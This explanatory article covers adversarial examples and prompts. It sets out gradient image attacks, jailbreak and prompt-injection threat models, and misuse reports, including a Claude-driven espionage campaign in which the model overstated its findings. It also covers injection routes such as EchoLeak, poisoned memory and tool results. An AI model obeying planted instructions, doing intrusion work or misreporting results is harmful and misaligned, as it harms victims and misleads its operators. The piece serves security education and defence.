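# Why attackers target large language models, and why adversarial prompts are hard to find

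## What are adversarial examples and adversarial prompts?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network behave wrongly. The classic case is a photograph that the network mislabels because of changes too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial prompt is an adversarial example in the form of text, and it targets a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. An image classifier only assigns labels, so it fails when the label is wrong. Because a language model does many tasks, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, look for prompts that cause harmful output rather than misclassification.

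### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier is a function that maps a list of pixel values to a label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) writes this as $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, where m is the number of pixel values and k is the number of labels. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so m is 3,072. The network uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to turn the pixel values into a probability for each of ten labels (cat, dog, ship and so on), and outputs the most probable one. The attackers discussed here change only the picture, not the weights.

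A language model is a function too, one that takes in text and produces text one piece at a time. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The train leaves at noon." might become the tokens "The", "train", "leaves", "at", "noon" and the full stop. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can read or write, usually tens of thousands or more. Given the first four tokens of the sentence, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. It might give "noon" 20 per cent and "midnight" 1 per cent (the figures are invented). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build an answer. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed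 by Adversarial Attacks* that most large language models learn from this same task, next-word prediction.

A chatbot application also wraps the conversation in special tokens that mark where each speaker's message begins, and ends it with a marker for the model's turn. Carlini and colleagues therefore write the model's input as $P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post}$, three pieces of text joined end to end. The attacker writes only X. The application supplies the last tokens before the answer, and an attacker who controlled those would have a much easier task.

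The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of often thousands of numbers that it uses in its calculations. The word "train" always starts out as the same vector, and every other token in the vocabulary has its own.

An attacker measures how close an attempt has come using the loss, a number that the attack tries to lower. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative log probability of a chosen output. Suppose the attacker wants the model to finish a sentence with "midnight". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If different wording earlier in the prompt raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. At a probability of 1, it would be zero. When the chosen output has several tokens, the total loss is the sum of the losses for each token, because their probabilities multiply.

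For each number in a continuous input, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. If the gradient for one coordinate of the embedding of "train" is −3, then raising that coordinate by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.03. A single backward calculation through the network (backpropagation) computes the gradient for all coordinates at once. An attacker can use it to adjust an image's pixels directly, but text is harder to attack this way because a slightly shifted embedding generally matches no token in the vocabulary.

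### An image attack, step by step

Suppose an attacker has a photograph that a network correctly labels "cat", and wants the network to label it "dog". Each colour value in the photograph lies between 0 and 255. The attacker may change every value, but none by more than 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, which is about 3 per cent of the range.

1. Put the picture through the network and compute the loss of the label "dog".
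2. Compute the gradient of that loss for each of the 3,072 values.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step, say 2, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, not its size.
4. Clip the result. Any value that has gone more than 8 from its original comes back to the limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 comes back into range.
5. Start again from the changed picture.

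In symbols, with α for the step size and L for the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, \text{dog}))\big)$$

A value that starts at 120 and increases by 2 at each step reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would raise it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128 because the total change is limited to 8. A value that starts at 252 stops at 255, the maximum, although the limit of 8 alone would allow 260.

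This is the targeted form of the attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, describes it with both limits, on the size of the change and on valid pixel values. In the untargeted form, the attacker lowers the probability of "cat", and any wrong label will do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the untargeted form on CIFAR-10 with the same limit and step size as above. They started from a random point within the limit and took 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test.

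Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changes of 3 per cent can be enough mostly because their effects add up. Networks multiply inputs by weights and sum the products. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε, using the sign of each weight to choose the direction that moves the sum the same way, the sum changes by ε × n × the average size of a weight. If that average is 0.05, for example, shifting one colour value by 8/255 changes the sum by less than 0.002, but shifting 3,072 values changes it by almost 5. In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change about as large as the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

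Random changes do not have this effect because they largely cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of the spread of that noise brought accuracy to zero.

The attacker does not need much luck in choosing a starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that each picture's final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They could not rule out some rare, much worse input that gradients fail to reach. In practice, though, an attacker who has the gradient of an ordinary image classifier can expect to succeed.

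Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Later in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for altered images. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search for such images to a single gradient step. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues repeated this step to produce the images for their adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from attacked images.

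That defence helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks against published models, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy falls from 94.78 per cent to 0.00 per cent at the 8/255 limit. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 per cent of clean pictures correctly and 45.8 per cent of attacked ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 defended models from the same leaderboard, published from 2018 to 2024. The best of them was 75.28 per cent accurate under attack, and the average was 53.44 per cent. Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, where the best defended model scored about 6 percentage points below the best undefended classifier.

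A perfect score is not a reasonable target, because people also get some attacked pictures wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small test in which people looked at the attacked pictures that the best network had got wrong. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, people would score about 90 per cent, some 15 points more than the network. That gap remains on thumbnail-sized pictures, after a decade of work on a precisely defined problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call it a "toy" problem and also "largely unsolved", and both descriptions seem fair.

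### Who attacks whom

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Carlini and colleagues describe two common threat models for language models, which differ in who is malicious.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and the user looks for a prompt that makes it answer them anyway. As a harmless example, a railway company might train its chatbot never to guess a departure time. If a passenger words a question so that the chatbot guesses, they have jailbroken it. The passenger is attacking their own conversation, so they don't need to hide the attempt from anyone in it.

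In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party who places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The same passenger might ask an assistant to open a web page and report when the train leaves. If someone has planted text in that page that makes the assistant reply "midnight", the passenger gets a wrong answer. Shayegani and colleagues describe a commercial example in which a seller hides text or an altered image in a product page to make a shopping assistant in the customer's browser more likely to recommend the product. Concealment can matter because a customer who notices the planted text may stop trusting the assistant.

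Researchers use the term "prompt injection" in different senses. Shayegani and colleagues apply it to attacks that directly produce an output of the attacker's choosing, regardless of who supplied the text. The narrower sense, which requires a third party and a victim, is more useful because it distinguishes two situations in which different people are harmed.

Neither threat model has a limit comparable to 8/255. An altered photograph of a cat must still look like the same cat for a different label to be a mistake, but a prompt has no original it must resemble. Rando and colleagues observe that in research on language models, the attacker can almost always write anything, from a persuasive story to a string of gibberish. They add that success has become harder to define. Anyone can check whether a label is wrong, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and many automatic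 judges have counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success.

The attack success rate, the usual measure of how well an attack works, can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of target behaviours that the attacker obtains at least once. If an attacker tries ten prompts on each of a hundred forbidden requests, and exactly one prompt works for each request, the success rate is 10 per cent of attempts but 100 per cent of behaviours.

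### What the attacker can see

The image attack above assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and so can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Shayegani and colleagues also mention intermediate cases, in which attackers know a model's architecture but not its weights, or have the weights from before the developer's final round of training.

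An attacker without full access to a detector can still attack it by practising on a substitute. Biggio and colleagues tested this on their PDF detectors, which counted keywords in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. When the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector, adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to get past the simplest detector. With limited knowledge, the attacker collected 100 files, used the real detector to label them, trained a substitute on those labels and attacked the substitute. The resulting files got past the real detector almost as often.

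An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works against another, and how well attacks transfer varies a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits on six small networks and recorded error rates from 2 to 87 per cent on networks the digits had not been built to fool. Mądry and colleagues found that transferred attacks were moderately weaker on CIFAR-10. A seven-step attack using the defended network's own gradients left it with 50.0 per cent accuracy, while the same attack built on a separately trained copy left it with 64.2 per cent.

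An attacker can know how a model is defended without knowing its weights, and vice versa. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. According to Shayegani and colleagues, defences for traditional models have usually worked against earlier attacks but failed against adaptive ones.

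## What does an attacker gain from a language model that other neural networks do not offer?

Attackers have different incentives with language models than with classifiers, mainly because a language model can supply something the attacker lacked, such as a working program, fluent Arabic or the contents of someone else's inbox. An attacker who fools a classifier changes one decision, so that a filter lets a spam message through or a phone unlocks for the wrong face. The attacker usually has everything else already, such as the advertisement or the stolen phone.

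### What a wrong label has been worth

Spammers were evading filters for money long before anyone computed an adversarial image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) collects cases like this, where someone plausibly has a motive to fool a classifier. A spammer doesn't care how odd a message looks as long as it delivers the advertisement, and some spammers build an image from scratch to carry it. Malware authors have similar freedom, because they can use any program that runs and does its damage. By 2018 the more sophisticated ones were encrypting their code and randomising the routine that decrypts it.

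Content filters have the same problem. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen so that copyright-detection software finds no match. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they tolerate a poor picture. Face verification protects something more valuable, since a thief who gets past it can unlock a stolen phone. Gilmer and colleagues cite a demonstration by hackers against the iPhone X, not an actual theft.

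None of these attackers needs to make a change too faint to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need to and found no compelling example, although well over fifty papers on defences had assumed small changes to a given input. Those papers often justified the assumption with the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

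Owners can also limit what an attacker gains by fooling a model. Statistical malware detectors make mistakes, so companies often assume that a determined attacker could fool them. These companies use the detectors to catch known malware from unsophisticated authors, or to sort files for human experts. An attacker who fools such a detector therefore gains less than its accuracy figures might suggest.

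### Real attackers mostly guess

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* whether criminals use the methods that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to look for phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the network gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which were left to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the network's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

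Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker picks the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster entry, because a few hundred extra queries can cost less than an expert's time. The detector is also rarely the only obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them.

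This evidence could miss successful attacks. The 9,000 pages were those the detector was unsure about, so a page that made it confidently wrong would never have reached the experts, and an incident database includes only what somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. Later work has mostly repeated the claim without searching for new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for network intrusion detectors and adds as a reason that an outsider can neither read such a detector's gradients nor easily query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, which seems close to what attackers ordinarily do.

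### What a language model adds

Refusal training is meant to keep a whole category of a language model's output from ordinary users, however they ask. As Rando and colleagues note in discussing jailbreaks, the developer wants to prevent a behaviour whatever the context. A classifier has no forbidden labels, because a network that sorts cats from dogs must be able to answer "dog", and the attacker only wants that answer for the wrong picture.

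Developers produce this boundary by further training a model that already has general abilities. Carlini and colleagues describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they dislike less likely. The railway chatbot that has learned never to guess a departure time may still be able to guess one. An attacker gains from crossing the boundary if the model can do the forbidden task better or more cheaply than the attacker's other options, so the gain grows as models become more capable, even if the rules about refusal stay the same.

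The attacker's goals are open-ended too. Someone attacking a spam filter wants one result, which is delivery. A language model has no single task, and Rando and colleagues point out that developers therefore state their limits in very general terms, such as a rule against harming others. One attacker may want malware and another a hundred invented citizens with opinions. No developer can list all such wishes in advance. (The same vagueness makes success hard to express as a loss, which hinders automated search.)

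*Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) lists further objectives. An attacker might steal the model, since training one is expensive, or extract private information from its training data. An attacker might also try to bias the model's answers, degrade it over time or make it answer particular questions falsely. Some of these objectives apply to classifiers as well, but a simple classifier, such as one that recognizes cats, is not worth much to steal.

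Private data matters more once a model works inside someone's accounts. Besides what it retains from training, the model has a context, the text it is given for the current task, which for an email assistant may include the user's messages. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a third party who gets such an assistant to send those messages out. An image classifier that receives one picture and returns one label has little comparable data to leak.

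The same example depends on tools, the programs through which a model can send mail, run commands or change files. A classifier can control something important, such as a door lock, but its output only selects from a few fixed actions. An attacker can use an assistant's tools to do anything the user has allowed the assistant to do.

Many products also use the same base model. Debar and colleagues explain that most organisations adapt an existing model because training a large one from scratch costs too much. An attacker who finds a weakness in the base model can try to exploit it in every product that uses the model, though the attempt may fail because each product adds its own instructions and checks.

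Labour may be the largest gain of all. An attack makes financial sense when

$$pV > C,$$

where p is the chance of success, V the payoff and C the cost. Suppose that one break-in in ten earns £20,000, so that an attempt is worth £2,000 on average (the figures are invented). If each attempt takes £3,000 of a specialist's time, nobody will bother. If a language model cuts the cost to £300, the same target becomes profitable. Fooling a classifier mainly raises p, and only where that classifier stood in the way. Cheap labour lowers C for almost any crime that involves a computer.

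### What attackers wanted and got in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers took login details, system configurations and internal data.

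By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one case, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's database, and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The software was mostly ordinary open-source tools for testing network security, so the group seems to have gained the equivalent of extra staff but little secret knowledge. Claude often overstated its findings, and some of the credentials it reported did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

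Most of the misuse that Anthropic finds is less ambitious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 64.7 per cent used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most wanted help with programming, and few had Claude carry out the break-in itself. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent between the two halves of the year, though the paper acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise.

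Some customers could not have done the programming themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. Anthropic's September 2026 report of the same name covers a wider range of aims and some clear failures.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes them | What they wanted | What they got |
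|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking political activist | Data from European parties, media and think tanks | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases |
| Espionage operators linked to Russia | Government mail and drone technology | Mail records from at least eight organisations, and a drone maker's development software |
| A French advertising agency | Political influence for paying clients | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most with little sign of real readers |
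| A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | A national phone surveillance system | A platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards |
| A Russian-speaking criminal group | AI companies' access keys and an unreleased Claude model | One company's keys, but never the model |

A language model made it easy for the advertising agency to produce thousands of articles, but the agency still had no audience. Across the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes, the widest genuine reach came where state media already had radio or television channels to distribute the material.

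In the last row, the attackers targeted a language model to steal access to language models. The group used a prompt injection, planting instructions in one AI company's automated testing system, which then leaked the keys it held. The attackers then went after roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with small changes to the same method. A thief can resell a stolen key or use it to run further attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity looks like the owner's. The activist in the first row ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A comparable trade in stolen access to a spam filter seems unlikely.

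Competitors may want the model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying Anthropic's models. The accusation comes from a rival, but it fits the first objective on the list by Debar and colleagues.

All of these reports come from a company that sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic states that the September 2026 cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about. We therefore can't tell from either source how common such attacks are.

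Some of the attackers in these cases got help without meeting a refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two units linked to Iranian security agencies, but did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software. Code that collects social media posts looks much the same whoever asks for it. The cases therefore show what criminals and governments gain from a capable model, but they are much weaker evidence of how much of that gain depended on a jailbreak.

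### What an attacker can have without a jailbreak

Much of what a model refuses to explain is already public. Debar and colleagues note that developers gather most training data from the web, where attackers can read it too. A jailbreak that yields a passage from a public manual saves the attacker little more than a search. A better argument for the value of jailbreaks is that a model can select the relevant passage, adapt it to the attacker's case and fix the errors. The benefit is again saved labour, for which the evidence in the misuse reports is also strongest.

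Open-weight models are a more serious objection. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy in private. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind the leading ones. An attacker with the weights does not need to search for a clever prompt, because a little further training may remove the model's refusals. Rando and colleagues add that it does not matter to such an attacker if this damages the model's other abilities, as long as the model keeps the forbidden one.

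If the estimate holds, someone willing to wait until October can get roughly what a jailbreak would have given them in June. This also limits enforcement, as the Malian system shows. The consultant used Claude to design and build the platform, but the finished product ran on local models, so it stayed in service after Anthropic banned the account.

Attackers still go to some trouble to get the leading models. One group in Anthropic's report sold customers discounted "Claude" access, secretly sent their requests to a different model and stole their login details. The fraud worked because people wanted Claude specifically. But this is weak evidence that a four-month lead matters much to criminals. Anyone content with an open-weight model never appears in Anthropic's records, and buyers of stolen keys may care more about free computing and a false identity than about quality.

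Open-weight models also give attackers only part of what they want. A model on the attacker's own computer can write malware, but it has no access to a victim's inbox and no permission to spend the victim's money. For those, the attacker has to reach the assistant the victim uses. Freely available models therefore reduce the incentive to jailbreak but barely affect the incentive for prompt injection.

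### Classifiers still guard money

Attackers still target classifiers, and language models have sometimes made those attacks easier. The espionage operators in the table used AI agents, which are language models that carry out a series of steps with tools, to watch for security products that detected their malware. When a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer flagged it. Anthropic does not describe any use of gradients. The operators automated the guessing that Apruzzese and colleagues had found people doing by hand.

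Financial services check identities before they open an account, and attackers still have reason to get around those checks. The Russian-speaking group that targeted AI companies also used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and automated the identity steps. In a separate scheme, it sent victims to lookalike pages that forwarded them to the real check. The check worked as designed, but after victims honestly completed it, the group took over their verified sessions.

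An attacker gains more from a language model when they lack skills or staff, or when somebody has already connected the model to valuable accounts. A thief who only needs one account approved may gain more from fooling a neural network that checks identities than from attacking any chatbot.

### Researchers want something else

Researchers attack language models far more openly than criminals do, and often for reasons criminals don't share. Carlini and colleagues write that research on adversarial examples serves both to prepare for real attackers and to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. For the second purpose, an engineer might test a self-driving car against a malicious opponent without expecting it to face a real one.

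Their own experiments mostly serve the second purpose. They tried to make chatbots produce toxic words, with targets of one to three tokens, because a program can check for such words with a simple search. An attacker would gain little from making a chatbot swear, but a model that can be steered to one forbidden word may also be steerable to more consequential output, though this has to be tested in each case.

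Rando and colleagues want papers to say whether they address a real security need or a scientific question, because the two require different evidence. A security study needs a plausible harm, and a scientific study needs a precisely defined problem. Papers have often described no real attacker and given no costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. So the number of published jailbreaks is a poor guide to criminal demand.

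The most useful measurement would be how much more harm an attacker could do, or profit they could make, with a jailbreak than with an open-weight model or no model. No one appears to have measured this for the crimes described here. Anthropic calls the extra harm done with AI "uplift" and judges it case by case from speed, scale and depth, without a comparison group. Guru and colleagues score how concerning an account's behaviour is, but they say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A direct test could have similar teams attack the same harmless practice network, varying only the model they may use. Until someone publishes such a result, the claim that jailbreaks benefit attackers rests on what attackers have been willing to attempt.

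## Where can an attacker reach a language model?

Until 2023, most research on adversarial prompts assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead planted instructions in material that an application would fetch for its model, an attack they called indirect prompt injection. The instructions steered code-completion tools and Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Even text hidden from the user on a web page influenced the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser.

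An application built on a language model can have many such points of entry, which together form its attack surface. The table lists them roughly in order of the access an attacker needs.

| Point of entry | Who controls the input | What the attacker sees in return |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat box | Any user | The full answer, within seconds |
| Programming interface | Any customer with an access key | The full answer, sometimes with token probabilities |
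| Documents, web pages and emails | Whoever wrote them | Usually nothing |
| Tool results | The tool's maker, or anyone whose text the tool returns | The maker sees what the model sends to the tool; others usually see nothing |
| Stored memory | The application, which saves notes from earlier sessions | Usually nothing |
| Images and audio | The user, or whoever made the file | Depends on how the file reaches the model |
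| Fine-tuning service | A customer who supplies training examples | The retrained model's answers |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Everything, including gradients |

### The chat box

A public chatbot is easy to attack because anyone can write to it in plain language. Greshake and colleagues note that such attacks take less technical skill, money and knowledge of the model than earlier attacks on machine learning. An attempt takes seconds and often costs nothing. Even a refusal can help the attacker by showing what to change. For example, if the railway chatbot declines to guess a departure time because it has no timetable, the passenger can paste in an old one and ask again.

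A classifier inside a larger system reveals much less. Suppose a bank uses one to flag suspicious payments. A customer can reach it only by making a payment, which the bank's software turns into numbers for the amount, time and country. If the payment fails, the customer does not learn whether the classifier, a fixed rule or an employee stopped it. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, and a spammer trying to get past a spam filter may not get even that, because nobody tells the spammer whether the message reached an inbox.

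A chatbot's user normally can't see the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, or any filters that check the messages. The provider can also record every attempt and close the account. But an attacker who can retry quickly may need only a few attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organisers then selected successful prompts and ran them against 19 models. One prompt per target behaviour worked for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten prompts per behaviour raised this to nearly 100 per cent for most models.

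### The programming interface

Businesses connect their software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts text from a program and returns the model's answer. An attacker with an API key can automate thousands of attempts. They can also write text that a chat box doesn't let users write, such as the system prompt and invented earlier answers from the model. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker writes much of $P_{pre}$ as well as X, though the provider usually still adds the markers at the end.

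Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so the attacker can detect progress even when the answer stays the same. If new wording raises the probability of "midnight" from 1 to 2 per cent, the chatbot will probably still answer "noon", but the loss falls from 4.6 to 3.9. The attacker can calculate this as long as "midnight" is among the tokens returned.

### Why a model can obey an email

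An assistant should read an email without following instructions in it. But the system prompt, the user's question and the email all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. The special markers between speakers cannot guarantee this separation, because they are tokens too and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. In the 2025 competition, text made to look like a new system prompt succeeded against every model.

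Programmers found a reliable fix for a similar problem in databases. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a railway website asks visitors for a station and pastes whatever they type into an SQL query. With the right punctuation, a visitor can make the database treat part of that text as a command, an attack called SQL injection. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot for the station and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already set, the database only compares the text with its station names, whatever the visitor typed.

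In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the slot that a parameterised query reserves for data. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The recruiter's software can label the CV as data, but the label is more text in the same sequence. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

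David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has permission to do something and is tricked into doing it for someone who doesn't. David C advises developers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should have no more permissions than the stranger.

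His argument shows that current models offer no guarantee. Some models can still be harder to confuse than others, because training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in fetched text.

### Documents, web pages and emails

Planting text for a model to read takes little access. An attacker might need only a website, a public code repository or the victim's email address. Greshake and colleagues write that attackers can also use search-engine tricks to promote a page, or rely on users to copy text from it and paste it into a chatbot.

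An attacker who hides instructions in a document doesn't see the model's response. A job candidate who hides them in a CV, for example, learns only whether they get an interview, perhaps weeks later. Attackers can practise on their own account with the same product, but they may not know what else the victim's assistant will read. Stealing data is even harder, because the assistant must also send the data to the attacker.

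A flaw called EchoLeak let attackers reach Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. Copilot answers an employee's questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data by sending the employee a single email, as Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025). The email contained instructions worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could fetch the email along with internal files and follow the instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

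Reddy and Gujral trace the flaw to mixing outside email and internal files in one prompt. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions, its filter for links in answers and its limits on which websites the software could contact. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

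EchoLeak showed that a widely used product could leak data this way, but Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it. Researchers demonstrated a similar leak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which can search the web and a user's Gmail account. The data left from ChatGPT's servers, so the victim's security software might have had no record of it.

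There is some evidence of planted text outside the laboratory, but most of it looks amateurish. Google searched for it in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Most matches were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the planted text seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and little of it used the advanced methods in recent research.

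Google's search left out social media, and a web archive contains no private email. Criminals do seem to be trying attacks by email. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant.

### Tools and memory

When a model uses a tool, the result goes into its prompt. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries warn that a tool can therefore send the model almost any kind of instruction. This can happen even if the tool itself isn't malicious. If a shopping tool returns customer reviews, for example, anyone who writes a review can put text in the model's prompt.

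A malicious tool gives its maker more control. The agencies note that attackers can publish one under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The maker also receives whatever the model sends to the tool, which is feedback that the sender of an email doesn't get.

Many assistants also save notes from one session and add them to prompts in later ones. An outsider normally can't write to this memory directly, but can plant text that leads the assistant to save a note for them. Suppose a web page gets an assistant to wrongly record that the last train leaves at midnight. A week later, the assistant may still give the user that time, even if the page no longer exists. Greshake and colleagues describe how an attack can persist across sessions by copying an injection into memory.

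The agencies conclude that every component added to an agent widens its attack surface. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Assistants like Copilot do not fit that description well, because they search a company's email and files.

### Images and audio

Many models accept pictures and sound as well as text. Greshake and colleagues built an example in which an image contained the attacker's instructions, and a recording could contain them as speech. Agents that operate a computer often work from screenshots, so an advertisement on the page can reach the model without the user choosing to show it.

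How much feedback an attacker gets depends on the route. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot gets a full answer, while an advertiser may learn nothing. With images, attackers can also use gradients to adjust pixel values, as they do against image classifiers.

### How often planted text works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, that measured these risks. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or banking in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. In each scenario, the participant controlled one passage of the material the agent read, such as part of an email, a code comment or a sidebar.

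In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an automatic judge scored its reply to the user. Most scenarios required the attack to pass both checks, so it also had to stay hidden from the user.

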